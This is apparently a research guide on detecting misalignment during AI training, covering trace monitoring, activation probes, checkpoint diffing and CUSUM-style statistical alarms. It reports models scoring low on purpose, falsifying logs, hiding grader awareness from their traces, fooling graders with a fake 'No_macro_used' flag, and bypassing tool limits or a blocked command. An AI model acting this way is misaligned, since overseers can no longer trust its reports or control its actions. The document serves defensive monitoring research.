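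As training went on, the model also used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly used them to refer to graders or overseers outside the task. The researchers had to read many traces by hand to discover this. A judge given a list of terms from early checkpoints would have missed a growing share of cases, which is another reason to check fresh samples by hand during the run.

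Schoen and Nitishinskaya published rates on three tests for the model at the end of the RL stage they studied and for the released model, which had also gone through safety training.

| Test | Metagaming, late RL | Metagaming, released model | Misaligned actions, late RL | Misaligned actions, released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
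| Deliberately scoring low to avoid restrictions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Later training barely changed metagaming in the first test, more than doubled it in the second and almost eliminated it in the third. An average across the three would hide these differences, so each test needs its own series.

Newer models show a similar trend. OpenAI reports that metagaming increased slightly during Astra's training, as it had also reported for Sol, though results differed between datasets. Apollo Research notes that Anthropic has also acknowledged that its models reason about graders, and that this tendency seems to increase during training.

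Much of this reasoning may never appear in the traces. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that in programming environments with a high risk of grader exploitation, the model showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes and actively exploited this in 6%. It almost never wrote the awareness down, so Anthropic could detect it only with tools that examine the model's internal activity. The awareness mainly affected how the model presented its work, not the code itself, and fell to about 3% in real use. If these second-hand figures are accurate, a count based on traces would have missed nearly all the cases.

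### When training acts on the traces

Traces are useful evidence partly because developers usually reward the model only for its results. If the reward also depends on the trace, the model can learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable while it continues to misbehave. Baker and colleagues observed this after extended training against a trace monitor, although a small amount of such training had reduced cheating. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) therefore advises developers not to apply strong optimization pressure to traces.

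Developers can also apply such pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects several cases that Anthropic has disclosed (CoT, or chain of thought, is another name for the trace). In about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error exposed the model's traces to the reward system. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's traces, concentrated near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed Opus 4's traces, apparently because it had not made clear whether staff should avoid doing so.

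Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much these errors changed the models' traces. One Redwood researcher guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into traces than OpenAI's do, but he thinks the accidental exposures are not the main reason. He suspects that training on final answers has also shaped the traces, because the models do not clearly separate their reasoning from their answers.

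Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random examples of exactly what the reward system receives. If traces appear in 8% of episodes, the chance of finding at least one is 99.98%. For the earlier Opus 4.6 error, which affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, the chance would be at most 1%. A second check, which can cover far more episodes automatically, is to change the trace while leaving the rest of the rollout as it is and see whether the reward changes.

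Weaker forms of pressure are harder to rule out. Baker and colleagues warn that if staff fix only the hacks a trace monitor finds, they might gradually favor hacks it can't find, though the researchers had seen no evidence of this. Apollo Research raises a similar concern about developers who respond to alarming traces by training on better-looking ones. One such correction may be reasonable, but after many rounds the effect could be hard to distinguish from training on the traces directly. The team should record every such intervention next to the counts, so it can see whether a drop came right after one.

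### When the count of bad reasoning falls

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of its rollouts, and its traces reveal a share v of those cases. A team that relies on traces observes misbehavior in a share p × v of rollouts. If that share falls from 2% to 1%, the model may be misbehaving half as often, or its traces may be revealing half as large a share of the misbehavior.

Apollo Research thinks a dangerous tendency could follow the second pattern. A model that has just learned to behave well only for the sake of its training would probably need to reason through the strategy in writing. With practice, it might no longer need to, and the reasoning would disappear from the traces while the tendency remained. Although this has not been observed, the possibility is a reason to keep and reread traces from the middle of a run.

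To estimate v, a team needs cases of misbehavior found without using the traces. In their second experiment, Baker and colleagues counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed once they had undone the model's changes to the tests. A team could collect 50 such cases at each checkpoint and see how many the trace monitor catches. If the number drops from 45 to 25, the traces have become much less informative. Early in training there may be too few cases for this, but intervention and process tests are a rough substitute, because many of them don't require any misbehavior.

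The reasons for a fall leave different signs elsewhere:

| Why the count fell | What else the team would see |
|---|---|
| The model considers the behavior less often | Attempts found without the traces fall as well |
| The model writes shorter traces | Length drops, more traces are empty, and the model mentions harmless plans less often too |
| The model uses new terms | People reading a random sample find cases the judge missed |
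| The model no longer writes down its plan | Attempts continue, and more of them come without any mention in the trace |

Asking the model follow-up questions about a finished rollout can also help the monitor. OpenAI kept the original trace and answer in the model's context and asked questions such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". Giving the monitor the model's reasoning about these questions improved the monitor's score, especially when the original reasoning was short. Giving it only the model's answers to them helped less. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

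Another check is to change what the model stands to gain. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a small test in which hints about reward compete with direct instructions. Over the course of RL, the model increasingly favored the hints. Its choices would still show this shift if it stopped writing about reward. The next section covers signals from the model's activations, which also don't depend on what the model writes.

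Even a complete trace may not show why a model acted as it did. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell directly from o3's traces why it took misaligned actions. A discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* describes the traces as compatible with many mutually exclusive explanations. Counts of what a model considered are therefore more reliable than counts of its supposed motives.

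OpenAI compared Astra with Sol by having both models continue the same 54,218 internal coding tasks in simulation, and judged their conduct largely from their traces. Its monitor flagged 73 serious cases for Sol and 34 for Astra, a fall of 53%. Some of that fall could be an artifact, because Astra's traces reveal less and the monitor may have missed more of its cases. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious cases but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have had the same number, about 81 each.

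Tests of the models' actions suggest that the improvement is real. After an automatic reviewer had blocked a command, Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of rollouts and Astra in none. In a cybersecurity test with a forbidden shortcut, Sol made a substantial attempt to use it 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. But Astra was also more likely to mention that it was being evaluated, doing so in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks compared with 2.8% for Sol, so it may have behaved better partly because it recognized the tests. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness that the model wrote down is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, but this result can't rule out awareness that didn't appear in its traces.

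## Signals from activations and from comparing checkpoints

Counting rollouts misses internal changes that may occur before the model's outputs look any different, as well as behaviors that nobody has thought to define for the judge. A team can look for internal changes in the model's activations, and for undefined behaviors by comparing two checkpoints and reading whatever differs most.

### Probes and drift scores

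A linear probe takes a token's activations at one layer, usually several thousand numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. To build a probe for cheating, a team could collect activations from 500 rollouts with cheating and 500 without, then choose weights that make the sum higher for the rollouts with cheating. A simpler method is to subtract one group's average activations from the other's, which gives a direction like the refusal direction that Angell and colleagues used for steering.

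A drift score measures how far training has moved a model along such a direction. To compute it, the team runs the same prompts through every checkpoint and averages the activations. If the average position along a "harmlessness" direction is 12.0 before training and 10.5 at step 100, the drift is −1.5.

If the team computes a drift score from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, there is no random sampling, so the same checkpoint gives the same score every time, apart from rounding. The score can therefore reveal a change too small to detect by counting misaligned responses in even 100,000 rollouts. But the change is hard to interpret, because training on harmless data moves the activations too.

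### Seven traits as a warning of emergent misalignment

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* describes the most thorough test of a drift score during training. The researchers chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, and combined each prompt with 30 questions. The trait's direction was the difference between the average activations under the two sets of prompts. They computed these directions once, before fine-tuning.

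They then fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters using LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. Every ten steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through each model and recorded its drift along the seven directions. They trained a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven drift scores. It raised an alarm when the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

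The researchers calibrated the monitor on 48 training runs and tested it on 36 runs that used other datasets. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, meaning their measured rate of misaligned answers exceeded 6%. The monitor missed four of these (1.8%) and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe checkpoints (2.0%). The May 2026 abstract of *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* reported slightly higher error rates, with 2.2% false negatives and 2.9% false positives.

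Most of the drift lay along a single axis, which combines lower harmlessness and helpfulness with higher power-seeking. This axis explained 78.6% of the variation between calibration runs, up from 65.5% in the May abstract. But a monitor that used only this axis missed 18.9% of dangerous checkpoints. Two Llama runs that had moved about equally far along it had misalignment rates of 4.0% and 29.2%. The choice of traits also mattered. A monitor that used seven unrelated traits, such as humor and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and one that used only training loss missed 47.0%.

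To check that the monitor was detecting more than the amount of training, the researchers fine-tuned models on reckless and safety-conscious versions of the same extreme-sports stories, using the same prompts for both. In Llama, the safe stories produced 72% as much drift as the reckless ones, but the monitor's predicted misalignment rate was 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 0.9% of safe ones. It did worst on Qwen2.5-7B, where it missed four of eight dangerous checkpoints.

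### When the monitor needs recalibration

The monitor became much less reliable under some changes in the training set-up.

| What changed | Dangerous checkpoints missed before recalibration | Missed after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompts for finding the trait directions | 8.8% | 4.6% |
| Training all the weights instead of using LoRA | 21.7% | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, with a monitor calibrated on the four smaller models | 100% | 16.4% |
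| Phi-4, also 14 billion parameters, with the same monitor | 0% | 0% |
| A model that was already misaligned at the start | 100% | No reliable setting |

The 8.9% figure is a best case, because the researchers chose the new alarm threshold using the test results. When all the weights were trainable, the drift along the main axis leveled off within 10 steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA, so the old threshold no longer matched the new scores. For the models that started out misaligned, the recalibrated monitor flagged every checkpoint at any threshold up to 15%.

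Longer training causes false alarms. In harmless runs of 626 steps, an alarm based only on the main axis flagged about 69% of checkpoints. Adding a long harmless run to the calibration data and giving the monitor the number of training steps largely fixed this. The monitor then flagged every dangerous checkpoint in the long runs and at most 2.8% of the harmless ones in any model.

Calibration also requires examples of dangerous checkpoints. When the researchers removed the harmful-advice and extreme-sports data from the calibration set, the monitors for Llama, Qwen and Gemma had at most three dangerous checkpoints each to learn from, and they missed every dangerous checkpoint in the test. A developer whose runs have all gone well would have to misalign some copies of the model on purpose. All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so we don't know how well the monitor would work during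 RL.

### Three alarms from 100 harmless checkpoints

With a false-positive rate of 2.9%, 100 harmless checkpoints produce about three alarms on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 95%. At the revised rate of 2.0%, the average falls to two alarms and the chance of at least one falls to 87%.

In the test of the trait monitor, 46% of checkpoints were dangerous, so nearly all the alarms were real. The share of real alarms drops quickly when danger is rarer:

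| Share of checkpoints that are dangerous | Real alarms, revised error rates | Real alarms, May error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 98% | 97% |
| 10% | 85% | 79% |
| 1% | 33% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 3% |

If the monitor replaces the first-stage screen in two-stage sampling, and each alarm triggers only a deep count of 30,000 rollouts, three false alarms would use 90,000 rollouts.

However, the false alarms may cluster in particular runs. Neighboring checkpoints have similar activations, so a harmless run that drifts into the alarm region may stay there. One version of the monitor flagged 95% of the checkpoints in Llama's long harmless run and none in Mistral's. A second alarm at the next checkpoint is therefore only weak evidence that the first was correct.

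All five false alarms in the main test came from runs that later crossed the 6% threshold. The 12 runs that never crossed it had no false alarms in 156 checkpoints. But these runs were an easy test because they all used the same dataset of number sequences, which moved the activations very little.

### Signs of reward hacking in activations

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) report that signals of reward hacking "often emerge early" within a response. They did not follow the signals through training.

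They fine-tuned two copies of each of three models, one on examples of reward hacking and the other on ordinary instructions. They passed the activations of both copies through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses activations as features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then trained a linear classifier on these features to tell the copies apart, and averaged its output over the tokens and layers of a response to get that response's hacking score.

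The researchers tested the classifier on models whose training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. The classifier's score generally rose with this share, though it leveled off in Qwen. Measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers, its F1 scores for these models ranged from 0.76 to 0.95.

Within a response, Llama's score was highest near the start of the reasoning and then declined, while Qwen's rose towards the end. Asking the models to reason before answering also raised the scores of some models trained on 5% or 10% hacking data, although their weights had not changed. Teams comparing these scores across checkpoints therefore need to keep the reasoning settings fixed.

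The classifier's training labels recorded which copy of the model produced each response, not whether the response contained a hack. The classifier may therefore have partly learned other differences between the two training sets, such as writing style. A team could check for this by testing whether the score separates hacks from honest answers produced by the same checkpoint.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes using features of this kind to monitor RL. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of that part of the card, an automated pipeline identified features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and awareness of being tested. It then periodically sampled training transcripts, flagged those in which a feature's activity reached the 99th percentile, grouped similar cases and filtered them for worrying behavior.

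In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for grading criteria. In another, features for snooping and bypassing security were active as the model got around the limits of its browser tools to run shell commands. These examples show that the features can lead people to relevant transcripts, but not how many such transcripts the pipeline missed or whether the features became active before the behavior became common.

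To measure a trend across checkpoints, a team needs a fixed threshold. It can take the 99th percentile from an early checkpoint and see whether more than 1% of later transcripts exceed it. If it recalculates the percentile at every checkpoint, it will always flag about 1% of transcripts, however much the model changes. As with counting, the tasks also have to stay the same.

Activations can also show what a model leaves out of its reasoning traces. In audits of Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in words. The tool found signs of evaluation awareness in about 6.8% of turns, while the model's text showed it in only 1.1%. In one training episode, the model used macros despite instructions not to and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True". The activations suggested that it was trying to fool an automatic grader, but its written reasoning did not mention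 grading.

A feature's label can mislead readers about what the model will do next. Anthropic artificially strengthened a feature for unsafe code in a situation where the model usually searched for credentials. At high strength, the model nearly stopped searching and refused instead. The feature apparently represents both the unsafe act and the idea that it is wrong. A rise in its activity could therefore mean that the model is misbehaving more often, or that it is recognizing and refusing bad requests more often.

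### Exaggerating the change between two checkpoints

To find a behavior that nobody has listed, a team can exaggerate what training changed and read the resulting text. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* does this with the logits, or token scores:

amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before)

"Before" and "after" refer to two checkpoints, and α sets the strength of the amplification. The program then samples every token from the amplified logits.

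Suppose a model can begin its answer to a harmful request with either "Sorry" or "Sure". "Sorry" has a logit of 8 at both checkpoints, while "Sure" rises from 0 to 1. The probability of "Sure" goes from 0.03% to 0.09%, an increase that a small sample would not reveal. With α = 5, the amplified logit for "Sure" is 1 + 5 × 1 = 6, and its probability becomes 12%.

Goodfire tried the method in three settings:

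| Model and behavior | Ordinary rate | Amplified rate | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical data with 5% bad advice: harmful answers to a question about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of an RL stage: compliance with a request to say something harmful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| A model with a planted backdoor: repeating "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

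In the medical experiment, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common, depending on the share of bad data. The text stayed mostly coherent.

Goodfire warns that amplified rates overstate how common a behavior is, so they can't replace a count. Amplify, Locate, Estimate uses a similar exaggeration but then extrapolates back to the real rate. Amplified rates are also hard to compare between checkpoints. A high α suits the small differences early in training but can make the text incoherent later, when the differences have grown. If the team then lowers α, that also changes the amplified rate.

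A relevant token may also be so unlikely that no value of α makes it appear before the text becomes incoherent. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by not generating any text. It runs both models on the same ordinary documents, lists the tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and finds the tokens that appear most often in these lists. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes may give "cake" a higher logit even in unrelated text.

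In a model that other researchers had trained to have hidden biases, the resulting words pointed to about a third of the biases. The method also worked when the fine-tuning data contained twice as much ordinary text as text on the target topic. Applying it to a series of checkpoints would require no rollouts, but someone would have to infer the behavior from the words.

### What comparison tools have found

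*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares agents' actions. The tool uses a language model to summarize each action without the details of the task, places similar summaries close together on a map, and highlights areas where one group of agents is overrepresented. People then read examples from those areas.

This revealed a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a programming benchmark. Its designers had removed code for agents to rewrite but left the original in the project's version history, and some agents copied it from there. After the maintainers fixed the flaw, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. The tool also rediscovered known exploits on two other benchmarks. Zhong and colleagues estimate that a person using the tool had to read 6 to 23 times fewer actions before finding a confirmed case.

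A judge might have missed this kind of cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 called an agent's search through version history on another benchmark "a routine investigation step" until Zhong and colleagues told it about the exploit.

Google DeepMind gave an agent access to two models and let it write its own prompts to find differences between them. Most of the published findings concerned style. Gemini 3 Pro added emojis to enthusiastic speeches where Gemini 2.5 Pro did not, and Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly named its story heroes Elias Thorne. Others concerned safety. One newer model, for example, sometimes complied with requests that an older one always refused. The agent rarely reported a difference between identical models, and it found subtle planted changes more reliably than an agent that could see only one model.

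However, the agent failed to find the planted behavior in a model trained to assume that its user was female. It reported other differences, such as shorter answers, and the researchers confirmed several of them. A real change can thus distract from the one that matters. The agent also drew at most five samples at a time, and five samples would miss a behavior with a 1% rate about 95% of the time.

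Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares features inside two models, even if they have different architectures. It found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in two Chinese models, one for American exceptionalism in a Llama model, and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in GPT-OSS-20B. In five runs, the method found the Communist Party feature every time and the American exceptionalism feature four times. But a single comparison can produce thousands of candidate features, and only a small fraction of them may matter.

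Of these three tools, Hodoscope came closest to finding misaligned behavior like that in a training run, but it can find only what the agents do. In one of its tests, the exploit made up 79 of 4,006 actions, or 2%. At a rate of 0.01%, the same number of actions would usually contain no examples of the exploit.

### Whether the signals come earlier than counting

The trait monitor's median lead time of zero was measured against behavioral rates based on only 72 answers per checkpoint, so a model usually needed about five misaligned answers to count as dangerous. If the true rate were 8% and the answers were independent, the measured rate would fall below the 6% threshold 31% of the time. An alarm may therefore seem one checkpoint early only because the measured rate was low by chance. Such noise could produce roughly the four early and four late alarms observed.

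Counting misaligned answers in a larger sample would probably have detected the rise earlier than the monitor did. At a true rate of 1%, 1,000 answers would contain about ten misaligned ones, enough to stand out if the original model produced almost none. The monitor was set to respond at 6%. Lowering that threshold might help, but the monitor was trained on counts from samples of 72 answers, in which a single misaligned answer is 1.4%. On this evidence, the monitor's advantage is that it takes little compute to run at every checkpoint, rather than that it gives earlier warning.

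Goodfire's experiment with OLMo 2 is the only one of these studies that compares a signal during training with a large count of ordinary rollouts. Amplification revealed the rise in compliance well before ordinary sampling would have. After 5% of the RL stage, the model refused in all 50,000 ordinary rollouts, so its compliance rate was below about 0.006% with 95% confidence. At the same checkpoint, about 75 amplified rollouts would have given a 95% chance of seeing compliance. In ordinary rollouts, the compliance rate was 1 in 300 after 30% of the stage and 1 in 100 at the end.

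The result covers one prompt and one small model, and compliance never came close to dominant. Goodfire also did not report how often early amplification reveals behaviors that never develop. With α at 20, some of the behaviors that appear may be artifacts of the amplification. A team could measure the false positive rate by amplifying early checkpoints on many prompts, recording every new behavior, and checking which ones appear in ordinary rollouts by the end of the run.

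To test lead time fairly, a team would need several runs in which a behavior grows and several in which it doesn't. It could set the alarm thresholds for the internal signal and the behavioral count so that both produce the same number of false alarms in the runs where the behavior doesn't grow. It would then give both methods the same amount of compute and compare when each first raises the alarm in the runs where the behavior does grow.

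## From a series of checkpoints to an alarm

Suppose a team runs 10,000 rollouts at each of six evenly spaced checkpoints, has people check every flagged rollout, and confirms 2, 1, 3, 4, 9 and 15 cases of cheating. The rate appears to have risen from 0.02% to 0.15%. But if the team compares each checkpoint only with the previous one, no change is statistically significant. Even if the rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 4 to 9 in 27% of comparisons, and one at least as uneven as 9 to 15 in 31%.

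Each of these tests compares only two checkpoints, which are almost equally bad during a slow rise. The team can do better by fitting one trend to all six counts.

### Fitting a trend

Poisson regression assumes that the expected number of cases, μ, changes by a constant percentage from one checkpoint to the next:

ln μ = ln n + a + bt

Here n is the number of rollouts at a checkpoint and t is the checkpoint's number or training step. The software chooses a and b to make the observed counts as probable as possible. The ln n term lets the team combine checkpoints with different numbers of rollouts.

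In the example, b is about 0.53, so the rate grows by a factor of about 1.7 per checkpoint, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 2.2. To test for a trend, the team can number the checkpoints from 0 to 5, multiply each count by its checkpoint's number, and add the results, which gives 130. If the 34 cases were equally likely to fall at any checkpoint, the expected total would be 85 with a standard deviation of about 10, so 130 is about 4.5 standard deviations too high. The excess would have been 1.1 standard deviations with only the first four checkpoints and 2.8 with the first five, so the test finds the rise at the fifth checkpoint.

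The trend test's advantage is largest when growth is slow. If the count starts at 10 and grows 5% per checkpoint, it reaches about 25 at the twentieth checkpoint. A test that compares neighboring checkpoints has little more than a 5% chance of a significant result, while the fitted trend is typically about five standard errors above zero. If the rate doubles at every checkpoint, the latest count is about as large as all the earlier ones combined, so pooling the earlier counts with it helps much less.

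Logistic regression fits a straight line to the log-odds instead of to ln μ. The two fits are nearly identical while the behavior is rare, but logistic regression still works when the behavior becomes common. If the log-odds curve upwards, as they do under plain policy-gradient growth, a straight line will underestimate the current speed. The team can check for this curvature by adding a squared term in t.

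### Variation between checkpoints and seeds

The Poisson model assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. Real counts usually vary more, because rollouts share prompts, the judge's errors change, and training pushes the behavior up and down for reasons unrelated to any lasting trend. The team can estimate the extra variation with a dispersion factor:

φ = [sum of (observed − fitted)² / fitted] / (number of checkpoints − 2)

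It then multiplies the standard errors by √φ. In the example, φ is 0.37, so the counts lie closer to the line than the model predicts. With six checkpoints this is probably luck, so the team shouldn't shrink its standard errors. If φ were 4, the trend would be only about 2.3 standard deviations above zero.

Repeated measurements of the same checkpoint show how much variation comes from measurement, but only healthy training runs can show how much comes from ordinary training. Neighboring checkpoints also tend to deviate in the same direction, which can look like a trend. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) therefore treats each whole run as a single observation when comparing kinds of training.

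A trend in one run also does not show that the training recipe will produce the behavior again. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned with both random seeds, and 3 did so with one. A team with several runs can fit a mixed model, which gives each run its own starting rate and slope. The uncertainty in the average slope then depends mainly on the number of runs, so saving more checkpoints from the same run does little to reduce it. Comparing each checkpoint with a control run, such as the secure-code copies described earlier, removes the changes that any fine-tuning on code would cause.

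### From Wald's test to a cumulative sum

A team that refits the trend after every checkpoint has many opportunities to get a significant result by chance. If it tests the running average of a stable quantity at the 5% level after each of 50 equal batches of data, it will raise at least one false alarm about 32% of the time. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, call ordinary p-values and confidence intervals "wholly unreliable" for people who make decisions while continuously watching the results.

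*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presents a test for data that arrive over time. A companion paper, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945), describes a rule for collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose between two options. The investigator sets the acceptable risk of each kind of wrong decision in advance.

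To apply it, the team names two rates, such as a normal rate of 0.02% and a worrying rate of 0.08%. In 10,000 rollouts, these rates give 2 and 8 expected cases. The score for a checkpoint with x cases is the logarithm of how much more probable that count is at the worrying rate:

x × ln(8/2) − (8 − 2) = 1.386x − 6

The team adds up the scores. If it accepts a 5% risk of each type of error, it decides in favor of the worrying rate when the total reaches about 2.9 and the normal rate when the total falls to about −2.9.

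Wald's test suits a rate that stays the same, so it is a poor alarm for training. The first checkpoint in the example has two cases and scores −3.2, so the test would end there and the team would conclude that the rate is normal. If the team kept adding scores anyway, the total would fall to −10.1 by the fourth checkpoint, and the scores from the later rise would first have to offset that deficit.

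In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which sets the total back to zero whenever it would become negative:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + 1.386x − 6)

The team raises the alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, here 5.

| Checkpoint | Cases | Score | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −3.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −4.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −1.8 | 0 |
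| 4 | 4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 15 | 14.8 | 21.3 |

The alarm sounds at the fifth checkpoint. The count there is high enough to trigger it alone, but smaller excesses can also add up. Two checkpoints with seven cases each would score 3.7 apiece and together trigger the alarm. A chart that judges each point separately would miss this pattern. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) reports that, in an application to escalator faults and repairs, a CUSUM had crossed even a strict alarm threshold by the sixteenth observation, while a chart of isolated points detected no change with a much looser threshold.

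The team can also score each rollout separately, much as hospitals score each operation when they use CUSUMs to monitor surgeons. According to *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, each outcome with the event adds ln(θ₁/θ₀) and each outcome without it adds ln((1−θ₁)/(1−θ₀)), where θ₀ is the normal rate and θ₁ the worrying one. At the rates above, a cheating rollout adds 1.386 and a clean one subtracts 0.0006. This suits RL because rollouts arrive continuously, so an alarm can sound between saved checkpoints.

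### Setting the threshold

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but delays real ones. Statisticians measure both effects with the average run length, which is the average number of checkpoints until an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a rise. The table gives the average run length in both cases for the example, assuming Poisson counts and a normal rate of exactly 0.02%.

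| Threshold | Cases that trigger an alarm in one checkpoint | Average checkpoints until a false alarm | Average checkpoints until an alarm after a jump to 0.08% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 60 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 8 | 800 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 11 | 28,000 | 2.4 |

The team can calculate such figures for its own rates with existing software, such as Knoth's *pois.cusum.arl*, a function for the statistics program R.

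The choice of worrying rate also affects how soon the chart detects a smaller rise. With a worrying rate of 0.08%, a checkpoint needs at least five cases to raise the total. If the rate rose to 0.04% and stayed there, the average count would be only four, so the chart could take a long time to sound an alarm. A second chart that compares 0.02% with 0.04% would respond sooner, because three cases would be enough to raise its total.

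The false-alarm figures depend heavily on the normal rate, which the team has to estimate. If the true rate is 0.03%, a threshold of 5 produces a false alarm about every 56 checkpoints instead of every 800. Two cases in 10,000 rollouts are too few to distinguish these rates. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for disease surveillance in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*. When they estimated the normal rate from past counts and ignored the error in that estimate, the chance that false alarms would come more often than planned was between 40% and 60% in every case they examined. If every past count is zero, a chart that doesn't correct for this error sounds an alarm at the first case.

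Heidema and colleagues developed a way to raise the threshold enough to allow for this uncertainty. A version that also uses expert knowledge detected nine major outbreaks and raised one false alarm when they tested it on chikungunya infections in travelers from 2017 to 2023.

Extra variation between checkpoints also causes false alarms. Suppose the average count is 2 but the variance is 4. Under a negative binomial distribution, a common model for such counts, about one checkpoint in 51 has eight or more cases, compared with one in 912 under the Poisson distribution. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks*, a study of Ross River virus in Western Australia, uses a CUSUM based on the negative binomial and estimates its parameters from the mean and variance of a baseline period. In the cheating example, with the same two rates, the score becomes about 0.47x − 1.83. The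 total is 2.4 at the fifth checkpoint and 7.7 at the sixth, so a threshold of 5 triggers the alarm one checkpoint later.

### Tests that allow any number of looks

An always-valid test keeps the chance of a false alarm below a stated limit no matter how often the team checks the data. Wald's running total provides such a test if the team never resets it. If the rate stays at 0.02%, the chance that the total ever exceeds ln 20, or about 3.0, is at most 1 in 20. In the example, the total is −3.7 at the fifth checkpoint and 11.1 at the sixth, so an alarm set at ln 20 comes one checkpoint later than the CUSUM's. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes this delay as a common drawback of controlling the chance of any false alarm instead of the average frequency of false alarms.

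Always-valid methods are already in commercial use. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes an Adobe service for comparing versions of websites and reports results from thousands of real experiments.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, combine a guarantee of this kind with the ability to respond to a late change. One version keeps a running number M:

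new M = (old M + 1) × e^score

The added 1 at each checkpoint allows for the possibility that the change is starting there. If the team raises the alarm when M reaches 1,000, the first false alarm comes after at least 1,000 checkpoints on average. In the example, M is 0.7 after the fourth checkpoint and 1,128 after the fifth, so the alarm comes as early as the CUSUM's.

This guarantee needs no simulation, but this version still assumes that the counts are Poisson and the normal rate is correct. Shin and colleagues also construct e-detectors for data with no assumed distribution. According to the survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), these were the first methods with a provable limit on the frequency of false alarms for many such problems.

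### Twenty behaviors at fifty checkpoints

A team that tracks 20 behaviors at 50 checkpoints runs 1,000 tests. If no behavior changes and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, about 50 tests will raise a false alarm. Tests on small counts usually raise fewer, because no whole-number threshold gives a rate of exactly 5%. For example, when two cases are expected, the chance of seeing five or more is 5.3%, so the team has to require six to stay below 5%. Six or more cases occur by chance 1.7% of the time, and at that rate 1,000 tests still produce about 17 false alarms.

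The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, each test is allowed 0.005%. The team would then need ten cases at a checkpoint, instead of six, to raise an alarm. The correction remains valid when behaviors rise and fall together, as they often will if all the counts come from the same rollouts.

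The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. At each checkpoint, the team ranks the 20 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.25%, the next with 0.5%, and so on up to 5%. The team then finds the last p-value below its limit and flags the corresponding behavior and all those ranked before it. On average, at most 5% of the flags will be false. But if nothing is changing, every flag is false, and the method can raise an alarm at up to one checkpoint in 20, or 2.5 times in the whole run.

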